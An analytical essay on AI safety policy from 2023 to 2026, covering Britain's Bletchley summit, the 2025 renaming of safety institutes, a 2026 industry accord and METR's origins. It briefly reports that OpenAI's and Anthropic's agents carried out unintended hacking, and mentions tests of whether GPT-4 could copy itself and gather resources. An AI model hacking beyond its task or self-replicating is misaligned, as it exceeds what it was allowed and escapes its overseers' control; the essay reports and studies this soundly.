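The influence of speculation was clearest in Britain in 2023. In May, Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to explain his concern, but added that people should not lose sleep over the danger. His government published the Government Office for Science's forecasts at the same time. Without those warnings, Britain would probably not have held a summit of that kind, and it might not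 have set up the institute.

Sunak had other motives too. In April 2023, before the extinction statement, his government announced the taskforce that later became the institute, with £100 million to build British expertise in large models. In June he said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. He was looking for a role for Britain in an industry dominated by American and Chinese companies, which gave him good reason to host a summit whatever he thought about extinction.

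The policy shift of 2025 came from a change in the American government's priorities and had little to do with evidence. No study that winter showed that the forecasts of 2023 were wrong, and research on biological risk was giving more reason for concern. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safety level in May 2025, less than two weeks before the Commerce Department took "safety" out of its institute's name. The American government now cared more about beating China and feared that rules would get in the way. In Paris, Vance warned other governments against working with authoritarian states on AI. The British government renamed its institute on the same day that it announced a partnership with Anthropic, which suggests that investment mattered in London too.

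By September 2026 governments could cite actual incidents, and the Finnish president's text did so in its opening lines. The accord's clause about unintended hacking closely matches what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. But nobody had recorded an AI-assisted biological or chemical attack, so the accord's mention of those threats still rests on forecasts like the one Amodei gave the Senate in 2023.

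Industry's interests explain the accord's form at least as well as fear does. Six companies avoided new legal duties by promising to do what several of them already did, while senators were discussing a law that would have let the government block their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu reported that its leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning gives a company a commercial reason to show that someone is checking its work. No signatory has said that it signed to head off legislation, so this explanation remains an inference from timing and incentives.

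The older speculation helped the evaluators more. METR grew out of a project that began in 2022 to test whether models could copy themselves and gather resources, and its staff examined GPT-4 for those abilities before OpenAI released it. GPT-4 failed the tests, as nearly everyone expected. But because some people had taken the possibility seriously that early, METR had four years of practice by the time Anthropic and OpenAI decided to give outsiders access.
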